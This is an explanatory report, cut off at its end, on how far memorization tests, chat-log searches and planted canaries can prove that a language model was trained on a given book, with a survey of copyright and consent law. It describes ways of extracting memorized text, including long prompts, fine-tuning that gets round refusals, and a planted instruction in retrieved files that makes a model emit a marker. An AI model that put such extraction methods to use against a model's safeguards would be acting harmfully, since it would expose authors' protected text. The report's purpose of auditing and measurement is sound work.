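A long match shows that the words, or something very close to them, were in the training data. They may have come from a licensed edition, a pirated one, a student's essay or a fan's website. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models they tested, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The passages contain famous lines that are widely copied online, so the match can't show that all of the companies had the novel.

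The longer and more continuous the recovered text, the less likely it is to come from scattered quotations. Claude reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter* in order, which is strong evidence that Anthropic's training data contained the whole book or nearly all of it. The match doesn't show where Anthropic got the book. Ahmed and colleagues compared the output with the Books3 copy, but training on any other complete copy could have produced the same match.

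Small differences between editions might help narrow down which copy a model was trained on, as copyists' errors do for manuscripts, but they can also mislead. Meta is known to have used Books3, whose copy of *Harry Potter* has the British "Mum". The text recovered from Llama has "Mom" in at least one of the same places, so an investigator who had only that text could easily have ruled out the one copy Meta is known to have used. The model may have learned the American edition from another copy, or it may tend to produce American spellings.

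A recovered passage is much stronger evidence of its source when few copies exist. If a model reproduced a thousand words from an unpublished manuscript, or from a paywalled chapter that nobody has reposted, the text could have reached the training data in very few ways. Even then, the match wouldn't show whether anyone had given permission.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Every Llama model in the 2025 book study was trained on *Sandman Slim*, but none had coverage above 0.4%. If Meta had used a failed extraction test to argue that it never trained on the book, its claim would have been false.

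The outcome also depends on how much text the tester puts in each prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens of *Beloved* at a time, they could extract about 12.5% of the book. When they gave the same model 800 tokens at a time, the figure rose to nearly 80%. Longer prompts didn't have this effect with a novel published after training, so the increase probably reflects memorized text rather than better guessing.

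Developers of commercial models add refusals and filters, which can hide text that a model has memorized. A developer may deserve credit for safeguards that keep a book's text from reaching users, but those safeguards are not evidence that the book was absent from the training data.

### What makes a text easier to recover

Duplication is probably the most important factor in memorization. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) lists it among the known causes, and cites earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The book studies fit this explanation, since the most fully memorized works are mostly very popular ones, with many copies and quotations online. But they don't isolate the effect of duplication, because nobody varied the number of copies while keeping everything else the same.

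For a novel that sold a few thousand copies, an extraction test would therefore probably fail even if the developer had used it.

Larger models memorize more. Liu and colleagues trained four sizes of model on the same data, and the number of sequences a model could complete rose from 76,648 at 350 million parameters to 175,813 at 2.8 billion, which is 2.3 times as many for eight times the parameters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also found less memorization in a 1-billion-parameter model than in a 3-billion-parameter one trained under the same conditions. Exact matches were so rare in the smaller model that the researchers had to compare the two using a looser measure of overlap.

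Model size only partly explains how much a model memorizes. The models that differed so much on *The Alchemist* all had around 70 billion parameters. Among Llama models of similar size, newer versions usually memorized more of a given book than older ones. Developers' choices about what training data to include, how many duplicates to remove and how long to train evidently matter a great deal.

Fine-tuning can also bring out text that a model memorized earlier but doesn't normally output. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles. Recovered text is evidence about the original training only if it wasn't in the fine-tuning data.

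*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) makes a much larger claim. It reports that researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some authors' books and then recovered as much as 85–90% of other books. They gave each model a detailed summary of a several-hundred-word excerpt, asked for the full text in the author's style and collected 100 answers. They counted a word in the book as recovered if it was part of a run of at least five words that also appeared in at least one answer.

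Cooper argues persuasively that this measure is invalid. A five-word match is far too short to rule out coincidence, especially with 100 answers per excerpt, and the summaries supply names, events and phrases from the book. The procedure removed matches of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but not matches that a model could assemble from words scattered through the prompt, as in the example of Frodo and the marsh. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported recovery was between 20% and 51%, although no answer contained a match of more than 20 words with its excerpt.

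A model's score can evidently triple without the model reciting any longer passages. In one of the study's comparisons, fine-tuning GPT-4o on artificial stories instead of real books raised its score on *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest match stayed at 18 words.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reports two controls, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with the answers generated for those unrelated books. They help rule out common phrases as the explanation, but not leakage from the summaries, because those answers came from summaries of the unrelated books. A better control would be to run the whole procedure on a novel published after the models were trained.

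The study's longest single match, however, was about 460 words, which no summary could explain, and Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine extraction. Fine-tuning therefore did reveal memorized passages, but how much of each book the models had memorized remains unknown. (Cooper also co-wrote most of the extraction studies described above, which use stricter measures.) People preparing copyright lawsuits have asked Cooper about citing the fine-tuning study, and the 460-word match would be stronger evidence for them than the 90% figure.

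## How often does training text appear in ordinary conversations?

Extraction tests show what a model can reproduce when someone tries to recover a text. Long copied passages also appear in answers to ordinary requests, such as for a recipe, a cover letter or code, but rarely. Published rates range from less than one conversation in a million to about one in 140, mostly because researchers used different definitions and searched different conversations.

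### Overlap with the web

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied everyday requests in *Measuring non-adversarial reproduction of training data in large language models*. They gave chat models harmless prompts and compared the answers with a snapshot of the web, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026). Licenses and code were among the texts the models reproduced most.

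Anyone can compare a closed model's outputs with web pages, but a match doesn't show that the page was in the training data, because much ordinary language is already online. Barmina and colleagues needed everyday English sentences that did not occur in OLMo 3's training data. They started with 2,000 sentences that volunteers had written for a public collection and discarded 826 (41%) because the whole sentence was already in the data. Some were probably there because the collection itself is on the web. Even so, a model that writes a sentence this ordinary will match the web without having copied any particular page.

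A snapshot of the web can also include pages that the developer left out of the training data, and pages that people posted after training ended, some of them written with the model's help. It lacks most of the paywalled articles and pirated books that authors are worried about, so finding no match doesn't rule out that the developer trained the model on them.

### Checking outputs against the complete training data

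Barmina and colleagues avoided these problems by testing three models whose complete training data is public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and learned from openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained further on a mix of two-thirds Danish text and one-third Comma's original data. The third model, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, learned from about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.

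The researchers indexed each collection so that a program could find, for every position in an output, the longest run of tokens starting there that also occurs in the data. The index for OLMo 3 alone takes up 52 terabytes. Unlike a web search, this method guarantees that any match is in the training data.

They tested four pairs of model and collection, with DFM Decoder counted twice because they checked it against both the English and the Danish text. For each pair and each kind of prompt, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens. The table shows how often an output contained at least 50 tokens in a row from the training data, with ranges covering the four pairs.

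| Prompt | Outputs with a match | Prompts with a match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence from a new source similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% | – |

The 50-token minimum matters because the everyday and similar sentences shared runs of up to 49 tokens with the training data, although none appeared there in full. With no minimum length, many of the matches were short outputs such as "Thank you!"

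The researchers also measured a version of near-verbatim recall, which Ahmed and colleagues applied to whole books. Recall was 4 to 57 times higher when the prompts were openings of training documents than when they were ordinary sentences. The researchers summarize such comparisons with the score p/(p + c), where p is the amount a model reproduces without an attack and c is the amount it reproduces when the prompt is training text. The score is 0.5 when the two amounts are equal, and it was between 0.02 and 0.20 for ordinary sentences.

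In three of the four pairs, the models reproduced about as much text or more with no prompt as with the openings of training documents. OLMo 3 reproduced clearly more, with a score of 0.74. The exception was DFM Decoder on the English collection, because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt. Given a single common English word, it reproduced about as much English text as it did with document openings.

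Most of what the models wrote without a prompt was boilerplate. The researchers inspected 100 matching outputs for each model and setting. Licenses and code made up about half of Comma's, and coding exercises and code made up 72 of OLMo 3's. DFM Decoder wrote formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. This version of OLMo 3 had no post-training, so a model can write coding exercises unprompted without the reward training that Morris inferred from gpt-oss's domino problem.

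Some of the matches could identify a single source because the matching text occurs exactly once in the training data, rather than in hundreds of documents. Such matches appeared in 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs, compared with 5.1% of outputs when the prompt was the opening of a training document. An outsider who saw one of these outputs would need the full index to know that the matching text was unique.

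The study also suggests that extraction tests overlook a lot of copying. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the models gave that document's true continuation in only 1.0–2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a tester who compares each output only with the document used in the prompt would miss them.

None of these models had been trained to chat, and Barmina and colleagues warn that such training could make copying more or less common. They also didn't test prompts that mention a book's title or author, as real users' prompts often do.

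### The ChatGPT and Copilot logs

The largest known collections of real conversations searched for copied text come from a group of lawsuits in New York. Authors and five groups of news publishers, including the *New York Times*, are suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their work. The court ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with personal details removed.

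OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the news cases in September, reports that the company's expert found 24 instances of verbatim text from the publishers' articles, or about one in every 830,000 conversations (0.00012%). By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, from 0.00011% for the *Times* and the Daily News group to 0.000002% for *The Intercept*. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

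These percentages don't all have the same denominator. In a sample of 20 million conversations, 0.000002% would be less than half of one, so *The Intercept*'s expert must have divided by a larger number.

OpenAI's memorandum on the book claims (2026), a separate brief in the authors' case, reports 14 instances of verbatim or nearly verbatim text from 212 books in the same 20 million conversations. The authors' side found 31 instances in a larger, overlapping set of 108 million conversations.

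In *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that the parties examined 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites. According to Microsoft, an expert for the publishers found 59,545 that shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had retrieved for grounding. Another expert found 51 cases of what Microsoft calls "substantial overlap" with articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting. Microsoft also reports 24 responses that matched at least 30 words from the books.

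| Text searched for | Conversations | Matches | Rate | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: news, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% | 830,000 |
| ChatGPT: books, OpenAI's expert | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% | 1.4 million |
| ChatGPT: books, authors' side | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |
| Copilot: news, publishers' expert | 8.2 million | 59,545 | 0.73% | 140 |
| Copilot: Center for Investigative Reporting | 8.2 million | 51 | 0.0006% | 160,000 |
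| Copilot: books, Microsoft's figure | 8.2 million | 24 | 0.0003% | 340,000 |

The number 24 appears twice by coincidence. OpenAI's 24 are pieces of news articles in ChatGPT conversations, and Microsoft's 24 are pieces of books in Copilot's answers.

The publishers dispute what the counts mean more than the counts themselves. Ian Crosby, the lead lawyer for the *Times*, replied to Microsoft that both companies had used the newspaper's journalism to build products that can substitute for it. His claim could be true even if neither chatbot ever repeated a sentence from the newspaper.

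### Why the rates differ by a factor of thousands

The highest rate in the table is more than 20,000 times the lowest, partly because the minimum length of a match varies. Of OpenAI's 14 book matches, 12 had 32 words or fewer, and the other two had 67 and 122. Only those two would meet the usual extraction standard of 50 tokens (about 38 words), a rate of one conversation in 10 million. The 16 words in the Copilot search are only about 21 tokens, and a headline followed by a familiar quotation could be that long.

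The rate also depends on whether the count covers confirmed copies or conversations worth a closer look. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) claimed the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million conversations might support their case. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations, 8 to 50 times the number of copies OpenAI's expert later reported.

The choice of conversations matters as much. Microsoft argues that its low rates are more impressive because the Copilot conversations all mentioned the publishers' sites. That is fair for news articles, but a conversation that mentions a newspaper's website is not obviously more likely to contain a passage from a novel.

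The ChatGPT sample, by contrast, covered conversations of every kind, and most presumably had nothing to do with the news. If 1% of the conversations were about the news, and all 24 matches were in that 1%, the rate among them would be 0.012%, a hundred times the published figure.

The ChatGPT searches also looked only for the plaintiffs' works, which number 10.8 million according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. A passage from another newspaper, a software license or the Bible would not have counted as a match. Barmina and colleagues counted any text in the training data, which helps explain why they found matches in 0.4–0.9% of outputs even with everyday sentences as prompts.

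Grounding, in which a chatbot retrieves text before answering, can produce matches even if the model wasn't trained on that text. In the 59,545 Copilot conversations, Copilot passed on text it had just retrieved, so the matches don't show that anyone trained a model on the articles. ChatGPT can also search the web, and users paste in articles and ask for the key quotations. Before attributing any of OpenAI's 24 matches to memorization, an expert would have to check that neither a web search nor the user had supplied the text.

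OpenAI's safeguards also lower the rate. The company trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and it screens outputs with a Bloom filter, a compact index that quickly tests whether a sequence is on a stored list. The filter may flag a sequence that isn't on the list, but it never misses one that is. OpenAI filled the list with sequences that its tests found the models likely to repeat. According to MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In*, the publishers complain that OpenAI added blocks and filters aimed at their works after they sued.

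Some evidence suggests that the filter is not the main reason for the low counts. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter. Adding the sample of 20 million gives 108 million, the number the authors' side searched. If these are the same conversations, most of them were unfiltered, and the search still found only 31 matches. But the two sides may have defined a match differently, so comparing their rates can't show how much the filter blocked.

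OpenAI's expert also ran his own test, prompting the company's models about 710 randomly chosen articles, and found no copied text in more than 68,000 outputs. The test was too small to confirm a rate as low as one in 830,000. Even if one output in 23,000 contained copied text, a test of that size would find none about 5% of the time.

### A rare event among a billion users

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says that more than a billion people use the company's models each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, and copied news text appeared at the rate OpenAI's expert found, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain it, or about one every eight minutes.

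This estimate is rough because it rests on only 24 matches. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 770 to 1,800 matches a week. OpenAI has also replaced the models in the sample, and many people have more than one conversation a week. Still, a screenshot of ChatGPT reciting a sentence from the *Times* is consistent with OpenAI's rate. People post the striking cases online, but not the hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations for each one, so a collection of screenshots can't show how common copying is.

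Few of these events would involve any particular book. Fourteen matches for 212 books is an average of one match per book in about 300 million conversations, and the rate varies widely between books. In the Copilot search, only 10 of the 212 books produced any match. The authors in the case include John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, whose books people quote far more than a novel that sold a few thousand copies. A search of 20 million conversations would probably find nothing from the lesser-known novel, whether or not OpenAI had trained on it.

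OpenAI's position in the lawsuit shows why a low rate is poor evidence that a developer didn't use a book. For the purposes of its motion, the company doesn't dispute that it used at least one of the 212 books in pretraining. It cites the low rate to argue that its use was fair, which is a separate question from whether the use happened.

### The dispute over access to the conversations

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations at all. In a motion filed on July 9, 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI spent two years hiding its ability to search for copied text.

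In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 one of its engineers, Vincent Monaco, declared that its systems could not search a large set of conversations for specific content. The publishers say that Monaco's testimony in April 2026 contradicted both statements. They say a program called Project Giraffe had given OpenAI tools for finding the publishers' articles in its training data, and that by June 2023, months before the *Times* sued, the program had also collected 78 million ChatGPT conversations with personal details removed.

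The motion also alleges that OpenAI skewed the sample. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million as a first step. They say OpenAI then deleted more than a million of the selected conversations, despite an order to preserve such records, and replaced them with others. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

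*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the *Daily News* who accuses OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman called the accusations false and accused the *Times* of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected with the case.

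OpenAI responded in court in August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes its argument that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in heavily litigated cases. OpenAI had argued earlier that the 78 million conversations came from the same pool as the sample and were not representative. The publishers report that OpenAI also told them in May 2026 that the set had been available for them to inspect for over a year.

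The court appears not to have ruled publicly on the motion. In March, Judge Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions. OpenAI has continued to rely on the sample, and PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that the company repeated the figure of 24 in October. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported on November 2 that the parties were still waiting for a decision on whether the case needs a trial.

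If the allegations about the sample are true, they probably matter more for grounding than for memorization. The publishers estimate that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the sample, and say this left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web. If the missing tenth had contained copied text ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 1.9 times the one OpenAI reports, or one conversation in 440,000, which is still rare. The publishers also say that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations or made them unsearchable. This is a bigger uncertainty, because nobody can check whether those conversations resembled the ones that survived.

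At the same rate, a sample of 120 million conversations would have contained about 144 matches instead of 24, narrowing the margin of error from roughly 40% to 16%. But it would not have corrected for any bias in which conversations OpenAI kept.

The publishers have also asked the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's outputs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their work. Such a finding would be a penalty for withholding evidence. It would bind OpenAI at trial, but it wouldn't measure how often copying happens. The results of OpenAI's own Project Giraffe tests might give a better idea of the frequency, but they are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

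## Can authors mark their work so that its use can be proved?

Before publishing, an author can insert a canary, a random string, into her work and later test a model for signs that it was trained on the string. Because she drew the canary at random from a known set of alternatives, she can calculate an upper limit on the chance of a false accusation instead of having to estimate it. She can't do this with an ordinary sentence, because she didn't choose it that way.

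### The ranking test

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. The test has three steps:

1. Before publication, the publisher draws one string from a known set, with every string equally likely, and puts it in the text.
2. Once a developer has released a model, a tester computes the model's loss on every string in the set.
3. The tester ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. If the planted string is among the first k, the tester concludes that the developer trained the model on the marked text.

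The false positive rate is at most k divided by the number of strings in the set. If the developer did not use the marked text, the draw had no effect on the model, so the model's ranking of the strings does not depend on which one was drawn. At most k strings can be in the first k places, and a random draw picks one of those with a probability of at most k divided by the number of strings. Since this holds for every model that the developer could have trained without the text, it also holds on average across them.

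There are a billion nine-digit numbers, counting those that start with zero. If the tester requires the planted number to rank first, the false positive rate is at most one in a billion. For a three-digit number that only has to be in the top ten, the rate is 10 in 1,000, or one in a hundred.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. A model may well assign 123456789 a higher probability than other numbers, but the publisher has only a one in a billion chance of drawing it. The tester can compare the publisher's number with 999 randomly drawn alternatives instead of computing a billion losses. It would rank first by luck at most once in a thousand times.

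The limit applies to a single test. If the publisher runs the three-digit test on 50 models, each model has its own top ten, so up to 500 of the 1,000 numbers could lead to at least one false accusation. If the number has nine digits and must rank first, the limit for 50 models is only one in 20 million.

### Keeping the draw honest

The draw has to be truly random. People who make up a "random" number tend to favor certain digits, and a model trained on their writing may favor the same ones.

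The unchosen strings have to stay secret. If they leak into the training data, the model may rank them above the planted one, and the test would fail to detect that the work was used.

The planted string must also reach the model only through the marked text. A heroine's name drawn at random would fail this condition, because reviewers and fans would repeat it. A meaningless string hidden in a web page's code is much safer, because programs that collect pages will copy it but hardly anyone will see it.

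A court would also want to know that the author didn't choose the string after seeing the model. Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025), in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, propose that a trusted third party issue the marks and record a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. An author could do something similar with a notary:

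1. She writes down the set of strings, the one she drew, the test she will run and the value of k, and adds a long random password.
2. She computes a hash of this file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.
3. She deposits the hash before publication and reveals the file only in court, where anyone can check that it produces the same hash.

If the number were hashed without the password, someone could discover it by hashing all billion nine-digit possibilities. The hash shows when the author fixed the number, but not that she drew it fairly. She could also have deposited a thousand files and revealed only the one that happened to support her claim. The notary can prevent both problems by drawing the number and registering only one for each work.

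### How much marked text the tests need

The ranking test limits false accusations but doesn't guarantee that a tester will detect a real use. Detection depends on how well the model learns the mark. The table shows how much marked text researchers used to get a detectable signal and what access they needed.

| Mark | Amount of marked text | Access to the model | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|
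| Repeated passage of 100 tokens | 1,000 copies in one book | Token probabilities | Pretraining |
| Random string | About 90 copies, sometimes 12 | Token probabilities | Pretraining |
| Secret pattern in reworded texts | About 600 short texts, once each | Token probabilities | Continued pretraining |
| Invented fact | 1,000 documents | Text only | Continued pretraining |
| Invisible characters | About 40 documents | Text only | Fine-tuning |
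| Linked pairs of words | 1,000 exam questions, three passes | Text only | Fine-tuning |

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) inserted repeated passages into 7,500 public-domain books. A partner team then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a collection that included the books. With 1,000 copies of a 100-token passage, the best test had an AUC of 75%. The AUC fell to 64% with 100 copies, and to 52%, barely better than guessing, with 100 copies of a 50-token passage.

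An AUC of 75% is far from proof, and reaching it takes a thousand copies of the passage. Those copies come to 100,000 tokens, about the length of the average book in the experiment, so a novelist would have to roughly double the length of her novel to include them.

Random strings worked better in a much larger model. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, studied BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters whose public training data contains many hashes that programmers had posted online. A hash looks like a random string, so they compared the model's loss on these hashes with its loss on random strings of the same length. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, and some of the longest gave a very strong signal after only 12 occurrences.

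Two long hashes occurred many times but gave weak results because most of the occurrences were in a single document, so they appeared at fewer points in BLOOM's training. A mark repeated throughout one novel may be harder to detect than the same number of copies spread across a newspaper's articles. This may partly explain why Meeus and colleagues needed so many copies, as may the smaller size of their model.

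*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) presents a method that does not use repetition. A language model rewrites each text several times, favoring a different secret set of words each time. The author publishes one version and keeps the rest private. If a model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the private ones, it was probably trained on them. In one trial, the researchers marked 44 newsletter posts totaling about 95,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, and mixed them into 3.3 billion tokens of other text. The method detected them with a p-value of 0.0024.

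That p-value may be too small. With one published version and five private ones, the ranking test alone would give a false positive rate of one in six. Rastogi and colleagues get much smaller numbers by treating each text as a separate comparison. This is sound if the author makes a separate draw for each text, but in the main experiments they drew once for each collection. A model that happened to assign higher probability to the published version's word choices could then do so in text after text without having trained on them. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) found in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that the method's false positive rate can exceed its stated level, which fits this explanation.

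### Marks that show up in text alone

These three tests need token probabilities, which the companies behind commercial models often withhold. Newer methods need only the model's answers.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, invented Heritage Pie, an Argentine dessert made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They drew the country and the three ingredients at random from lists. They then continued training OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text plus 1,000 documents about the pie, and afterward trained it to answer questions. Its answers about the pie had the right details 76.5% of the time.

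The random draw lets authors calculate the chance of a lucky match. Four lists of 50 options give 6.25 million combinations. Any four details made up by a model that wasn't trained on the work would have a 1 in 6.25 million chance of matching the draw.

Li and colleagues mark documents with characters that don't display on a screen. Each mark has a cue and a reply, which the author places in different parts of a document. The tester gives the model text containing the cue and checks whether the reply appears in its output. A mark counts as detected only if the model produces its reply more often than any of the replies from 99 unused marks, so the false positive rate is at most 1%. The method detected 29 of 30 marks, and the model never produced an unused reply in more than 100,000 attempts.

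Huang and colleagues spread their mark across 250 pairs of ordinary words, such as "primarily" and "occurs". They had a language model lightly edit exam questions so that the paired words appeared together more often. After fine-tuning models on these questions, they asked each model 20,000 times to write a question and counted how many of the pairs appeared together unusually often.

The proof works as before, with the outputs fixed and only the draw random. For example, if 10% of all possible pairs occur together unusually often in a model's outputs, a random draw of 250 pairs should include about 25 such pairs. Roughly one draw in 10,000 would include 45 or more by chance.

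Huang and colleagues detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at a false positive rate of 5%. When they diluted the marked questions to 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, they still detected the mark in the two larger models (8 and 9 billion parameters) but not in the two smaller ones. They leave pretraining to future work, and Li and colleagues also limit their claims to fine-tuning, so a novelist worried about pretraining can't yet rely on either method.

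*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes a related design for private files that a chatbot retrieves while answering. A tester puts a random marker in a file and instructs the model to add an odd sequence of emoji, punctuation or letters to its answer whenever the marker is present. If a later version adds the sequence without the instruction, that would suggest the developer used those conversations in reward training.

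### When a planted phrase reaches many users

Nobody knows how often models trained without the book would produce an ordinary name from it anyway, but the chance that they would produce a randomly chosen phrase has a known limit. Suppose an author draws six words at random from a list of 10,000 and hides the phrase in her web pages. There are 10^24 possible phrases. If chatbots then write a trillion (10^12) six-word sequences for all their users, and no developer used the marked pages, the chance that any of these sequences matches the phrase is at most 10^12 divided by 10^24, or one in a trillion.

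The length of the phrase matters because users produce so much text. Three words from the same list make only a trillion possible phrases, so a match could easily be luck, even if it seemed remarkable to the person who got it.

A single report of the six-word phrase would be enough. More reports would add little, except to show that the phrase didn't come from one person's prompt. Someone would also have to check that the chatbot had not retrieved the marked page while answering.

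However, the phrase may never appear. Cui and colleagues had to ask about the pie, and Li and colleagues had to supply the cue. Copied text is rare in ordinary conversations, so an author who waits for users to report her phrase could wait a long time. The word pairs come closest to an unprompted signal because they appear in answers to a generic request, but a tester has to count them across thousands of outputs to detect the signal.

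### How marks fail

Developers clean their training data, which can remove marks. Cui and colleagues found that a standard filter for repeated text removed about half the copies of a planted 100-token passage but missed random strings of ten characters. A filter designed to find marks caught both. The documents about Heritage Pie passed every filter because each was worded differently. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly proposes protecting repeated passages by planting near-copies instead of exact ones.

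Invisible characters survived six common cleaning procedures in Li and colleagues' tests, but a developer who knows about them can easily delete them. Thoroughly rewriting the text could remove any of these marks. Removing a mark makes the test miss a real use but can't cause a false accusation.

Marks can also make a text worse. Of 40 abstracts that Rastogi and colleagues had reworded, the original authors preferred the new version of 4 and accepted 24, but wanted minor edits to 11 and major edits to one. Such changes may be tolerable in an abstract, but few novelists would let a program rephrase every paragraph. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which readers don't notice but software processes as different characters. When Rastogi and colleagues marked a trivia benchmark this way, one Llama model's score fell from 69% to 44%.

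Publishers can hide marks in the code of a web page, where readers won't see them. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a standard web-crawling program collected a passage hidden this way. Hidden marks don't help if the developer trained on a scan of the printed book.

A fan who pastes a marked chapter into a forum may paste the invisible characters too, so a positive result shows that the developer used some marked copy, not necessarily the author's own. Using a separate mark for each edition would narrow down which copy was used. Li and colleagues put up to 50 different marks in the same fine-tuning data and could still detect them.

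Someone who learns the mark could also plant it in unrelated text, and a developer who trained on that text would wrongly appear to have used the author's work. Li and colleagues say that their method doesn't protect against this. The author therefore has to keep the mark secret until the test. She may be able to use it only once, because if she reveals it in a lawsuit and news sites print it, later models could learn it from those sites.

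A positive result also reveals little about how much of the work a model has memorized. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) notes that recovering a canary does not reliably show whether other training records are vulnerable.

None of these methods work on copies already in circulation. An author can mark a new edition, but a developer may already have the old one. The hashes in BLOOM's training data suggest a narrow exception, since nobody had planted them as marks. If an old document happens to contain a random code that appears nowhere else, a tester can still compare that code with codes that nobody used, but very few novels contain one.

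## What can an audit establish about permission?

Suppose the novelist had hidden a random string in her book before it came out, and a company's model later ranked that string first among a billion alternatives. She could then prove that the company trained on her text, but not that it broke the law or a promise. Her publisher might have licensed the book. The company might have copied the text from a fan's website, relying on a rule that allows such copying unless the rights holder objects. Even a company that used a pirated copy might argue that the training itself was legal.

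An audit of a model's outputs can also miss training that wasn't permitted. If a company promises a business customer that it won't train on the customer's files and then trains on them, it has broken its promise even if the model never repeats a word of them.

### Whose permission counts

Consent means something different in copyright, contract and data protection law.

| Area of law | What it protects | What counts as permission | How use without permission can still be lawful |
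|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The wording of a work, but not its ideas | A license from whoever owns the right | An exception applies, such as text and data mining in the EU or fair use in the US |
| Contract | Whatever the parties agreed to protect | Acceptance of the terms | The developer never agreed to the terms |
| EU data protection | Information about an identifiable person | Specific, informed and freely given consent, which the person can withdraw | The developer has another legal basis, such as legitimate interests |

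Under copyright law, a book's author may not be the person who can give permission to use it. If she signed the relevant rights over to her publisher, the publisher can license the book without asking her, and any complaint she has is against the publisher.

In the EU, a developer may not need a license. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, which is automated analysis that looks for patterns, unless the rights holder has reserved that right. For online text, the reservation has to be machine-readable, and many sites use a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that web crawlers should skip. The novelist can put this file on her own site but not on a fan's, so a developer that obeys every robots.txt file it finds may still collect her chapter from the fan's site.

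A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a website's terms forbid scraping, the site's owner has to show that the developer accepted them. But a contract can protect things that copyright doesn't, such as an unpublished theory that a user typed into a business account.

Under EU data protection law, consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data. South Korea's regulator faulted the developer of the chatbot Iruda for relying on vague consent, but a developer in Europe might not rely on consent. It can claim a legitimate interest if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that purpose. In May 2025, after a preliminary review, a court in Cologne accepted this argument and refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users who had not objected.

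Many writers expect more than the law requires. For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 writers from North America. Some cared a great deal about what kind of institution was collecting their writing. EU law makes a similar distinction, since it lets research organizations mine works even if the owner objects. Gero and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,400 Authors Guild members, which found that almost all opposed training without permission. A developer can therefore comply with the law and still use writing in a way that most of the writers concerned would have refused.

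### Song lyrics in Munich

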